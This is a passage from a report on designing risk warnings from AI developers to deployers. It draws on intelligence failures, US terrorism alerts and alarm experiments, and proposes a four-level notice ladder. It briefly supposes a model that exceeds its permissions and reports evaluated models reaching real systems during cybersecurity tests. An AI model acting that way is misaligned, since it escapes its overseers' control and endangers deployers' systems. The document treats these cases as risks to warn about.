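Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel's leaders trusted Elazar and Zeira equally in May, when Elazar put the chance of war at 50% and Zeira put it at 10%. After no war came, the leaders should have reduced their trust in Elazar's judgement from 50% to about 36%. If both men had repeated their estimates in October, the leaders should have put the chance of war at 24%, instead of the 30% they would have reached without the May alarm. Such a small drop would rarely change a decision about calling up an army. So if the May alarm caused the failure, the leaders probably reacted to it more strongly than the evidence justified.

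The spring alarm may not have been false. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later claimed that he never meant to attack in May and only wanted Israel to think he would. According to other accounts, Egypt and Syria planned a spring attack and postponed it. If they did, Elazar lost credibility because he warned of a real plan that was then postponed, as the Dutch source did in 1940.

### Waiting for unambiguous warning

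Copple uses the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue against military plans that take effect only once warning becomes unambiguous. She once watched American officers argue for more than 90 minutes over how to define "unambiguous warning" for a plan, and they ended further apart than when they began. She reasons that if planners can't agree on what would count, commanders will keep looking for more proof until the attack begins. She wants plans to start from ambiguous warning, judged by an adversary's posture and its readiness for war.

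Pearl Harbor is her other main case. On 27 November 1941, the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a sudden move in any direction. Nearly a year earlier, the admiral commanding naval forces in Hawaii had written that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported approaching aircraft, but an officer told them to disregard the report because he thought the planes were American. The two commanders in Hawaii could have acted on the information they had, but they waited for a clearer warning.

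Copple chose cases in which the attack came, which makes the earlier signs look more persuasive than they were. Some alarming signs lead to nothing, as in May 1973. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia surprised Western analysts, many of them worried for a long time that Romania would be next, although Grabo saw almost no evidence of troops gathering there. A government that acted fully on every ambiguous warning would spend a great deal on threats like the one to Romania.

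Acting can also be dangerous. Grabo points out that mobilising an army is costly, frightens the public, and might provoke an adversary that had not yet decided to attack. She also rejects always assuming the worst, because warnings would then soon lose all credibility. But she makes an exception for disasters so large that even a low probability justifies action. If American leaders had thought in early December 1941 that there was a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet.

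Copple's argument is strongest when protection takes longer to put in place than the clearest warning would allow. Israel needed two days to call up its reservists, so a warning that became certain only on the last morning came too late for its plan to work. If the hospital needs six weeks to isolate a model, an alarm that sounds when an intruder is already inside doesn't leave enough time. The hospital has to decide on slow steps like this while the evidence is still ambiguous, though it can wait for clear evidence before taking steps that need only minutes, such as disconnecting a server.

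Clear evidence does not always convince people. About three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence warned their governments. Russia then massed forces near the border and, days before the invasion, set up field hospitals there. Copple reports that the invasion still surprised France and Germany because they refused to believe that Putin was serious.

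### Warnings that prevent the harm

Israel's spring alarm may also have been misleading because, if Egypt did plan to attack in May, Israel's preparations might have helped to put it off. The political scientist Avi Shlaim described this possibility in 1976, in a passage that Betts quotes. When analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise, their success makes the prediction false and discredits them. A self-negating warning like this is a harder case than a warning about an attacker who merely waits, because the attack never comes to prove the analysts right.

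The reverse mistake is to praise someone for predicting that nothing will happen. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and he told them they were wrong. His two mistakes were about the world wars, but he boasted that he had been wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96%.

Grabo uses the Cuban missile crisis to show that a warning can be correct even if the attack is averted. The United States never attacked the Soviet missile sites, because the Soviet Union thought an attack was likely and removed the missiles. Anyone in Moscow who had warned of an American attack had judged the situation correctly.

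She also shows why analysts should look at what caused a delay, and why an attack that doesn't happen is good news only if the means to carry it out are gone too. In early August 1968, the Soviet Union reached a shaky political agreement with Czechoslovakia instead of invading, and American assessments began to put less stress on the threat. But the troops stayed where they were, their readiness was increasing, and they invaded on the night of 20 August.

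Simple counts of hits and false alarms don't work for such cases. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of judging each warning as a success or a failure, and proposes a typology instead. Copple borrows a chain of steps from the strategist Thomas Mahnken that allows finer distinctions: collecting information, interpreting it, deciding whether to act, and choosing the right action. The next table applies a shortened version to four cases.

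| Case | Interpretation of the threat | Leaders' response | Did the attack come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, May 1940 | The source gave the correct date | Did not alert their forces | Yes |
| Israel, May 1973 | Disputed | Called up some reservists | No |
| Israel, October 1973 | Intelligence officers took it for an exercise | Called up reservists too late | Yes |
| United States, before February 2022 | Correct | Believed the warning | Yes |

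The Dutch and October 1973 cases went wrong in different places and needed different remedies. The Dutch needed leaders who understood why the dates kept changing, and Israel needed analysts who questioned the Concept. The American case hardly went wrong at all. Judged only by the last column, these three cases would look alike, and May 1973 would be the one false alarm.

An evaluator could keep a similar record for each AI notice, showing the probability it stated, what deployers did, and whether the weakness still exists. If the hospital isolated its model and no attack came, the evaluator would not simply record a false alarm. But this also makes it easier for a careless evaluator to excuse almost any mistake as a prevented harm. Before sending the notice, the evaluator should therefore write down what evidence would show that the notice was wrong, such as a repaired test in which the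 model scores no better than its predecessor.

### The "specific and credible" rule

Governments often try to limit false alarms by warning the public only about threats that are specific and credible. A threat is specific if officials know something about the target, the method or the time. It is credible if they have good reason to believe the information.

The bombing of a Pan Am airliner in 1988 showed how hard the rule can be to apply. On 5 December, a man telephoned the American embassy in Helsinki and said that somebody would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration passed the threat on to airlines, and the State Department sent it to embassies. The embassy in Moscow posted a notice for the Americans there. Ordinary passengers heard nothing. On 21 December, sixteen days after the call, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight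 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The journey had started in Frankfurt with a connecting flight.

Investigators later concluded that the call was a hoax unrelated to the bombing. If they were right, the threat was specific but not credible, and it matched the attack by coincidence. A public warning would have saved lives, but if airlines publicised every hoax, passengers would soon ignore the warnings.

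AI evaluation results usually have the opposite problem, since they can be credible but not specific. The strict rule would block a warning about them, just as it would have blocked one about the Helsinki call.

The rule is right to require credibility, because a threat that nobody has reason to believe doesn't raise the probability of harm. The argument for also requiring specificity is that people often can't do anything about a vague warning but worry, a common complaint about the colour-coded terrorism alerts the United States introduced in 2002. But details tend to arrive late or never, so a government that insists on them will often warn too late. Some precautions also work without details. Isolation protects the hospital's records even if the hospital doesn't know who will attack or when.

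A better test is whether recipients could act usefully on the information. American aviation law moved partly toward this test after the Lockerbie bombing. The Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 lists a threat's specificity and credibility among several factors in deciding whether to tell the public about it. The others include whether officials can counter the threat and whether passengers and crew could reduce their risk if they knew about it.

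### Warning insiders but not the public

Many of the victims' families were angriest that some government employees had seen the Helsinki warning and ordinary passengers had not. The 1990 act lets officials notify selected travellers of a threat to civil aviation only if it applies to them alone. The State Department adopted a similar policy, known as "no double standard", for the security information it gives its own staff overseas.

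Under this duty, officials must treat people who face the same danger alike, but they don't have to publish everything. The drawback is that officials who aren't allowed to warn only a few people might decide to warn nobody. An embassy with a doubtful report could keep it from its own staff to avoid having to announce it publicly.

A developer can create the same kind of double standard. Suppose it finds that a new model sometimes exceeds its permissions, and stops its own engineers from connecting the model to important systems. The hospital and the retailer face the same risk from their copies, so the developer should tell them too. It would be hard to defend changing its own practice because of the result without mentioning the result to customers.

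Cyberattack is a partial exception, because a public warning can also help attackers. A developer can justifiably tell some people first if they can reduce the danger for the rest, but not merely because they are its largest customers and pay more. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for example, stood to benefit everyone who used the software they repaired. An early notice to a few should also have an end date, after which the developer tells the others as much as is safe to share.

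### Where AI differs from intelligence work

Grabo's method depends on a rival state that has intentions. States seldom assemble a large invasion force without expecting to use it, so a sudden military build-up is often the best evidence that a government means to attack. A higher hacking score has no such link to anyone's plans. It may rise only because the developer trained the model to write better code. Evaluators should therefore be more cautious than Grabo about concluding that something will probably happen because it has become possible.

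Precautions are also safer because there is no rival state to provoke. Mobilising an army might start the war that the government hoped to avoid. A criminal who finds that the hospital has isolated its model might look for another victim, but won't attack the hospital in response.

Intelligence officers warn a small number of leaders who can question them, but their warnings often fail to get through. Grabo found that analysts are usually so anxious not to seem alarmist that they under-warn, and that leaders may have to infer that they have been warned. She insists that a leader must know that he has been warned. A developer with thousands of deployers can't meet with each of them, and a phrase like "cannot rule out" in a long model card is even easier to miss than a cautious briefing. The developer can at least send its notice to a named person at each deployer and ask for a reply.

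Government leaders can also weigh the whole country's losses against the cost of mobilising and make one decision, whereas deployers decide separately, with different costs and information. One hospital's error therefore need not spread to the others. In Israel in October 1973, by contrast, one group's belief in the Concept left the whole army unprepared. Hospitals lose this advantage if they all rely on the same mistaken summary from the developer.

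Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for AI evaluators than for intelligence services. The US Navy did not share its war warning of November 1941 with the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii, because the commanders there had orders to tell as few people as possible. American intelligence publications could not mention the Cuban missiles for a week after they were discovered. An evaluator usually has no secret sources to protect. It can publish how it ran a test and how often the model succeeded, and a second team can repeat the test on the same model. No one could run a similar check to find out whether Elazar would have persuaded his colleagues in October 1973 if there had been no alarm that May.

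Some details should still stay private. A full account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for criminals, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores on the test meaningless. The evaluator could give those details to a few outside experts and publish the experts' opinion of the result.

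## Designing warning levels for deployers

A developer that sends more than a few warnings will want to grade them by level, so that deployers can tell a mildly worrying result from an alarming one. The United States graded its public terrorism warnings this way from 2002 to 2011, usually with little detail about what might happen.

### The colour-coded alerts

The Homeland Security Advisory System had five colours, from green for a low risk of terrorist attack to red for a severe risk. Federal agencies had to follow it, but it was voluntary for states, cities and companies. In its first two years, the national level stayed at yellow, the middle colour, except for five periods at orange totalling 14 weeks, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditors. Each colour combined the likelihood and the severity of an attack, so orange could mean that a small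 attack was likely or that a severe one was possible but unlikely.

The auditors sent questionnaires to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. Many of those that replied had first heard about a change of colour from the news. They generally received no specific information about the threat, and said this made it hard to judge whether they were in danger or to choose protective measures.

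Of the 40 states that described their response to the orange alert of December 2003, 16 mostly strengthened existing measures, 6 mostly added new ones, 5 mostly carried on as before, and 13 did a mixture. One local government did nothing because nobody had told it about any possible target. Another's emergency staff were too busy answering 911 calls.

The federal agencies' extra costs for two alerts in the spring of 2003 came to less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year. But the daily cost ranged from about $190 at one agency to $3.7 million at another, and these figures leave out work that staff dropped to stand guard. Some agencies and states said that staying at orange for more than a few days drained their security resources. They called this "code-orange alert fatigue", though it was closer to overload than to a loss of trust in the alerts.

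More specific information seems to have helped. One agency said its costs fell during the third alert the auditors studied because specific information allowed it to choose suitable measures instead of general ones. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the system, could have learned more from these differences. After the December alert, 33 of the 40 states said the department had asked what they had done, but only 8 said it had asked whether the measures worked.

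Later changes were narrower. In 2004 the department raised the level to orange only for financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, and in 2005 only for public transport. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It then left air travel at orange for more than four years. The national level never fell below yellow, so for most travellers the colour became a routine part of being at the airport.

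The system had lost credibility well before it ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* reported that the circumstances of the changes, and officials' explanations for them, had cast doubt on the system's usefulness and credibility. The Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) listed vague warnings and the lack of specific protective measures among the problems for Congress to consider. In 2009, a panel reviewing the system for the department found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst lacked confidence in it.

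In April 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no colours and no permanent level. The new system began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as officials safely could, recommend precautions, and end on a stated date unless officials extended it.

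These changes were sensible, but the department set the threshold for an alert so high that it issued none in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a third kind of message, the bulletin, to describe general trends rather than specific threats. It then issued bulletins one after another, often as the previous one expired. A warning system needs a lowest level that is easy to issue for vague information, and an expiry date achieves little if the sender renews every message out of habit.

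### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

Engineers have tested graded warnings more carefully than governments have. A likelihood alarm uses several levels to show how probable it is that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a tracking task while monitoring a four-number display, and found that likelihood alarms could help them divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. The experiment had only four participants, so it showed little more than that the idea was promising.

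*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product. With the ordinary alarm, 43% of alerts concerned a faulty container. The graded version gave the same number of alerts but split them into "warnings", which were right 29% of the time, and "alarms", which were right 88% of the time.

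When participants couldn't check a container themselves, they acted on about 70% of the ordinary system's alerts. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. They trusted the graded system more and got more of their other work done. When participants could inspect a container before deciding, those with the ordinary system inspected almost every container it flagged. Those with the graded system inspected nearly all the containers that triggered warnings but acted on most alarms without inspecting.

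The gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a similar experiment with 44 students, people made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, but they missed just as many faulty containers. With the four-level system, they acted on all 16 alarms and on 12 of 18 middle warnings, which were right half the time. They acted on only 1 of the 34 lowest warnings, which were right 18% of the time.

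Participants in this experiment were right to ignore the lowest warning. They lost 2 points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. A hospital with a cost-loss ratio of 2% should act on a warning that is right 18% of the time, but nobody in these experiments faced a ratio that low. The results show that people can respond differently to different levels, but not that they will act on a low level when the possible loss makes it worthwhile.

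Other studies give less support to extra levels. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft and found no benefit from three warning levels over two. But their levels reflected how close the other aircraft was, which isn't quite the same as how likely the alert was to be right.

The strongest challenge comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's own laboratory. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey added an ordinary alarm with a strict threshold, whose alerts were right 69% of the time. Participants acted on every alert and missed fewer faults than people using any other system, even though the strict alarm flagged fewer faults. A single strict alarm can therefore do better than a graded one when errors have the same consequences for all its users. The consequences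 differ among a developer's customers, and a threshold strict enough to suit the retailer would leave the hospital unprotected. There is still a case for levels, provided each deployer receives a clear instruction and doesn't have to interpret a scale.

### Probability and confidence

The experimenters set the success rates of the plant's alarms, so those rates were known. An evaluator has to estimate the probability of harm from the evidence so far, which may be strong or weak. A warning needs to include both the probability and the evaluator's confidence, meaning how firmly the evidence supports the estimate, because they affect different decisions.

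Suppose a clinic receives notice of a 10% chance of losing $1 million over the next year, and it can prevent the loss by spending $70,000. If the estimate is based on thorough tests and no better tests are coming, the clinic should pay now. That saves it $30,000 on average, while waiting a month would reduce the saving to about $22,000.

Now suppose the developer has little confidence in the 10%. It thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a better test next month will show which. If the clinic pays today, it still saves $30,000 on average. But if it waits for the test and pays only if the figure is 19%, it saves about $52,000, even after allowing for a month without protection. A clinic that saw only "10%" couldn't tell whether the developer was confident in that figure. The hospital, which needs to spend only $20,000, should isolate its model at once in either case.

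A notice that said only "cannot rule out" would leave out the probability, so the clinic couldn't even begin the calculation.

### Why words fail

Many warnings express probability in words, and people read the same words very differently. In 1951, the CIA office that wrote the US government's main intelligence estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the estimate assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

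In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixing the meaning of a few phrases. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, and "probable" about 75%, each with a stated margin. American intelligence agencies now use a scheme derived from Kent's, Intelligence Community Directive 203. In its 2015 version, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The directive also bars analysts from putting a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

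Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers will interpret its terms as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from climate change reports that use "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the official definitions. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers.

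Such scales pose a further difficulty for AI warnings. In the invented example, an "elevated" grade means a 10% chance of harm, which the American directive calls "very unlikely". A hospital board reading that phrase would probably do nothing, although the hospital should act on any chance above 2%. These scales describe how surprised a reader should be if the harm occurs, which can be a poor guide to whether a precaution is worth taking. A notice to the hospital should give the percentage and the loss it applies to.

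Numbers also have a weakness, because the people who produce them tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

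Officials who answered in words were overconfident too. Some used phrases from an American intelligence scale, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Switching from words to numbers therefore helps readers understand what the writer means, but it doesn't make the writer's judgment more accurate.

Friedman also found a bias towards believing the statement a question asked about. Some officials estimated the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110%, though they should not have exceeded 100%. An evaluator who is asked how likely a model is to help attackers may overestimate the chance in the same way. A developer could ask a second evaluator how likely the model is to make no difference, and check whether the two estimates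 add up to more than 100%.

These officials were answering quick surveys, and more careful analysis may be more accurate. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the forecasts too cautious. The surveyed officials were still good at judging which statements were more likely to be true, so an evaluator's ranking of models may deserve more trust than the percentages attached to it. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence gave noticeably better answers, mostly because they claimed less certainty.

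Friedman advises moving estimates closer to 50%, which could mislead people about rare harms. Many of his questions came in opposed pairs, so about half of those statements were true. If serious break-ins affect 1 deployment in 200, an evaluator who fears being overconfident should move an estimate towards 0.5%, because moving it towards 50% would make every test result look like an emergency.

### A ladder of four rungs

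The warning levels below are this report's proposal, based on this evidence and on the consequences of false alarms and misses. No regulator or developer uses them as a standard, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

| | Note in the documentation | Targeted notice | General warning | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A result is clearly more worrying than the last model's, or hard to interpret | Some identifiable deployers should take a precaution, but most need not | Most deployers should take a precaution, or the developer can't tell who is exposed | Deployers' precautions would leave too much risk to them or to others |
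| Recipients | Anyone who reads the model card | A named person at each exposed deployer | Every deployer, and the public if outsiders are also at risk | Customers who lose access, then other deployers |
| Content | Old and new scores, and any change of threshold | Possible harms, size of loss, probability, confidence, what is unknown | The same in brief, without details that help attackers | Which functions the developer is limiting, for whom, and why |
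| Recommended action | Normal upkeep | One or two measures that suit the group | Steps worth taking anyway, and which ones to bring forward | Move to a fallback and keep existing protections |
| Expiry | The next round of tests | A stated condition, with a review within 90 days | 30 days, unless new evidence justifies renewal | When the model passes a named test, with a monthly review |
| Withdrawal or correction | A dated change that leaves the old text visible | A message to the same people, with the measures they can undo | The same channels, with equal prominence | Access returns in stages, with the reason |

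The warning levels differ in who has to act. At the first level, nobody does. At the second, a few deployers do, and at the third, most do. At the fourth, the developer acts because it can't leave the matter to its customers. This avoids a problem with American colour-coded warnings, which indicated only "more risk" and left each state to work out its own response. Because the levels depend on who has to act, they don't rise strictly with probability. A 3% risk to a few hospitals might justify a targeted notice, while a 40% risk of trivial losses might justify only a note.

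Restricting access is a decision about safeguards, but a developer will often combine it with a warning. It belongs among the warning levels because deployers also need notice of restrictions. A hospital that loses access to a model overnight may have nobody available to write the summaries the model had been writing.

The cost-loss rule determines when to send a targeted notice, but it requires a probability that the developer may not have. Without one, the developer can give a break-even figure instead. For example, it might tell hospitals that isolation is worthwhile if they put the yearly chance of a $1 million loss above 2%, and explain which results make it think the chance could be that high. A break-even figure is less useful than a probability but much more useful than a statement that the developer "cannot rule out" a loss.

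Notices should also make it easy to reply. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. The hospital's staff may be the first to see whether a warning was right, but the developer may never find out if the notice gives no contact for reporting it.

The 30- and 90-day periods are judgements, since no study compares different lengths. Requiring new evidence for renewal matters more than the exact length. If the developer has learned nothing new by the expiry date, it should replace a general warning with a note in the documentation. The underlying danger may not have changed, but by then most deployers will have taken whatever steps they are going to take, and repeating the warning would mainly teach them to skip it.

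A developer can end a warning for three reasons, and should tell deployers which one applies. The warning may have expired, in which case a hospital that isolated its model can keep it isolated if that causes little disruption. The developer may have removed the danger by fixing the weakness, in which case the hospital can reconnect the model, or the test may have been wrong.

One faulty test setup can affect several developers' results at once. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to an opinion column in SC Media. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for developers, traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. The columnist wants evaluators to record each run's test environment version and network settings, and to notify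 every client whose runs used a faulty setup. If each warning included the same details, a developer that learned of a fault could identify within a day which warnings to correct.

### Three trials of the ladder

In the invented example, a model graded "elevated" carries a 10% chance of harm. The developer would send a targeted notice to the hospital and to other deployers with ratios below 10%. The retailer would get only the note in the documentation. For a model graded "high", both the hospital and the retailer should act, so the developer would send a general warning.

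With this arrangement, the hospital and the retailer together lose an average of $13,230 per model. If the developer sent everyone the same warnings and they all complied, the average loss would be $16,600 with the lower threshold and $33,360 with the higher one.

The saving depends on putting deployers in the right group. A hospital that the developer wrongly leaves out loses an extra $20,130 on average, while a retailer that it wrongly includes loses an extra $3,370. The developer should therefore include any deployer with more than about a one-in-seven chance of resembling the hospital.

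Of 390 deployments graded "high", 200 would end in serious harm if nobody took precautions. If 80% of deployers acted on the warning and their precautions always worked, about 40 deployments would still end in serious harm. A developer that believed those numbers shouldn't rely on a warning alone and should also consider restricting access.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a harder case because nobody has a probability for it. Its cyber abilities were stronger than its predecessor's and above the alert threshold, but below the critical level. On the ladder of warning levels, this result calls for a note. There was no sign that Gemini's deployers faced more danger than anyone else, so a notice targeted at them would have reached the wrong people.

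DeepMind published such a note in its model card, but without the cyber scores that the ladder would require. Under the ladder, DeepMind would also explain that an alert threshold is partly a forecast about later models, so that a hospital whose network changes would take a long time could start them early. If DeepMind had evidence that criminals could hijack a hospital's copy of the model more easily than before, a targeted notice would be the right level of warning.

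OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August 2026 about GPT-6 Astra calls for two warning levels at once. The model was still unreleased, so access was already restricted and no deployer had a copy to isolate. A warning could help only those whose networks and software the model might later help someone attack. They needed a targeted notice if OpenAI could identify them and a general one otherwise.

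In that notice, OpenAI would have explained whether the doubt came from strong results or from weak tests, and given the date of the next assessment. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, so recipients would have had a 25-day head start on slow repairs. If OpenAI had instead cleared the model, as DeepMind eventually cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for weapons risks, it would have withdrawn the notice and explained why. The repairs would still have been useful against other attackers.

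### Too many levels, too much detail, and self-assessment

Four levels may be more than people can use. The United States had five colour-coded levels and used only two of them nationally, and students who received three kinds of alert in the chemical plant study treated the lowest much like the all-clear. Different developers might also use the same words for different things. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is still no standard way to classify AI incidents, which makes severity ratings from different companies hard to compare.

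Confusion is less likely if deployers never have to learn the warning levels. The developer uses the levels to decide whom to tell and what to ask of them. A hospital that is asked to isolate a model by a certain date doesn't need to know that this is the second of four levels. If a developer finds even this too complicated, it should drop the general warning first and leave it to a public body such as the NCSC, because the targeted notice does the most to let the developer treat the hospital differently from the retailer.

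Details in a warning can also help attackers. GAO noted that terrorists may change their targets or methods after reading a specific warning. The Department of Homeland Security partly avoided this problem by sending its more detailed advisories only to the industries and regions concerned. A developer that writes to thousands of deployers can't rely on secrecy in the same way, because it should assume that one of them will leak the notice.

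A developer can tell a hospital to cut a model off from its patient database without explaining how the model broke into a test network. Isolation works even if a criminal reads the notice. If the advice would reveal an unrepaired weakness, the developer should first tell the people who can repair it.

The most serious objection is that the developer would be judging itself. It would run the tests, estimate the probability and choose the warning level, and it might lose sales by issuing a warning. The Department of Homeland Security had trouble setting its colour-coded threat level even though it had no product to sell. Its officials told GAO that their decisions to change the colour were "inherently judgmental and subjective", and they hadn't written down the procedure for making them.

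A developer can write down its triggers before testing the model and let an outside evaluator see both the triggers and the results. A public log of its notices would also help, but because harms are rare and there are only a few notices a year, the log would take far too long to expose a biased developer.

The officials Friedman surveyed were similarly overconfident about present facts, which he could score immediately, and about future events. Evaluators could therefore check their calibration faster by practising on questions that will be answered within weeks, such as whether a second laboratory will reproduce a score, or whether a model will solve more than half of a new set of challenges. An evaluator whose predictions made with 90% confidence came true only 60% of the time would have to lower its confidence before sending the hospital another notice. Good results on these questions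 wouldn't prove that an evaluator could estimate the chance of a real attack, which also depends on criminals' plans.
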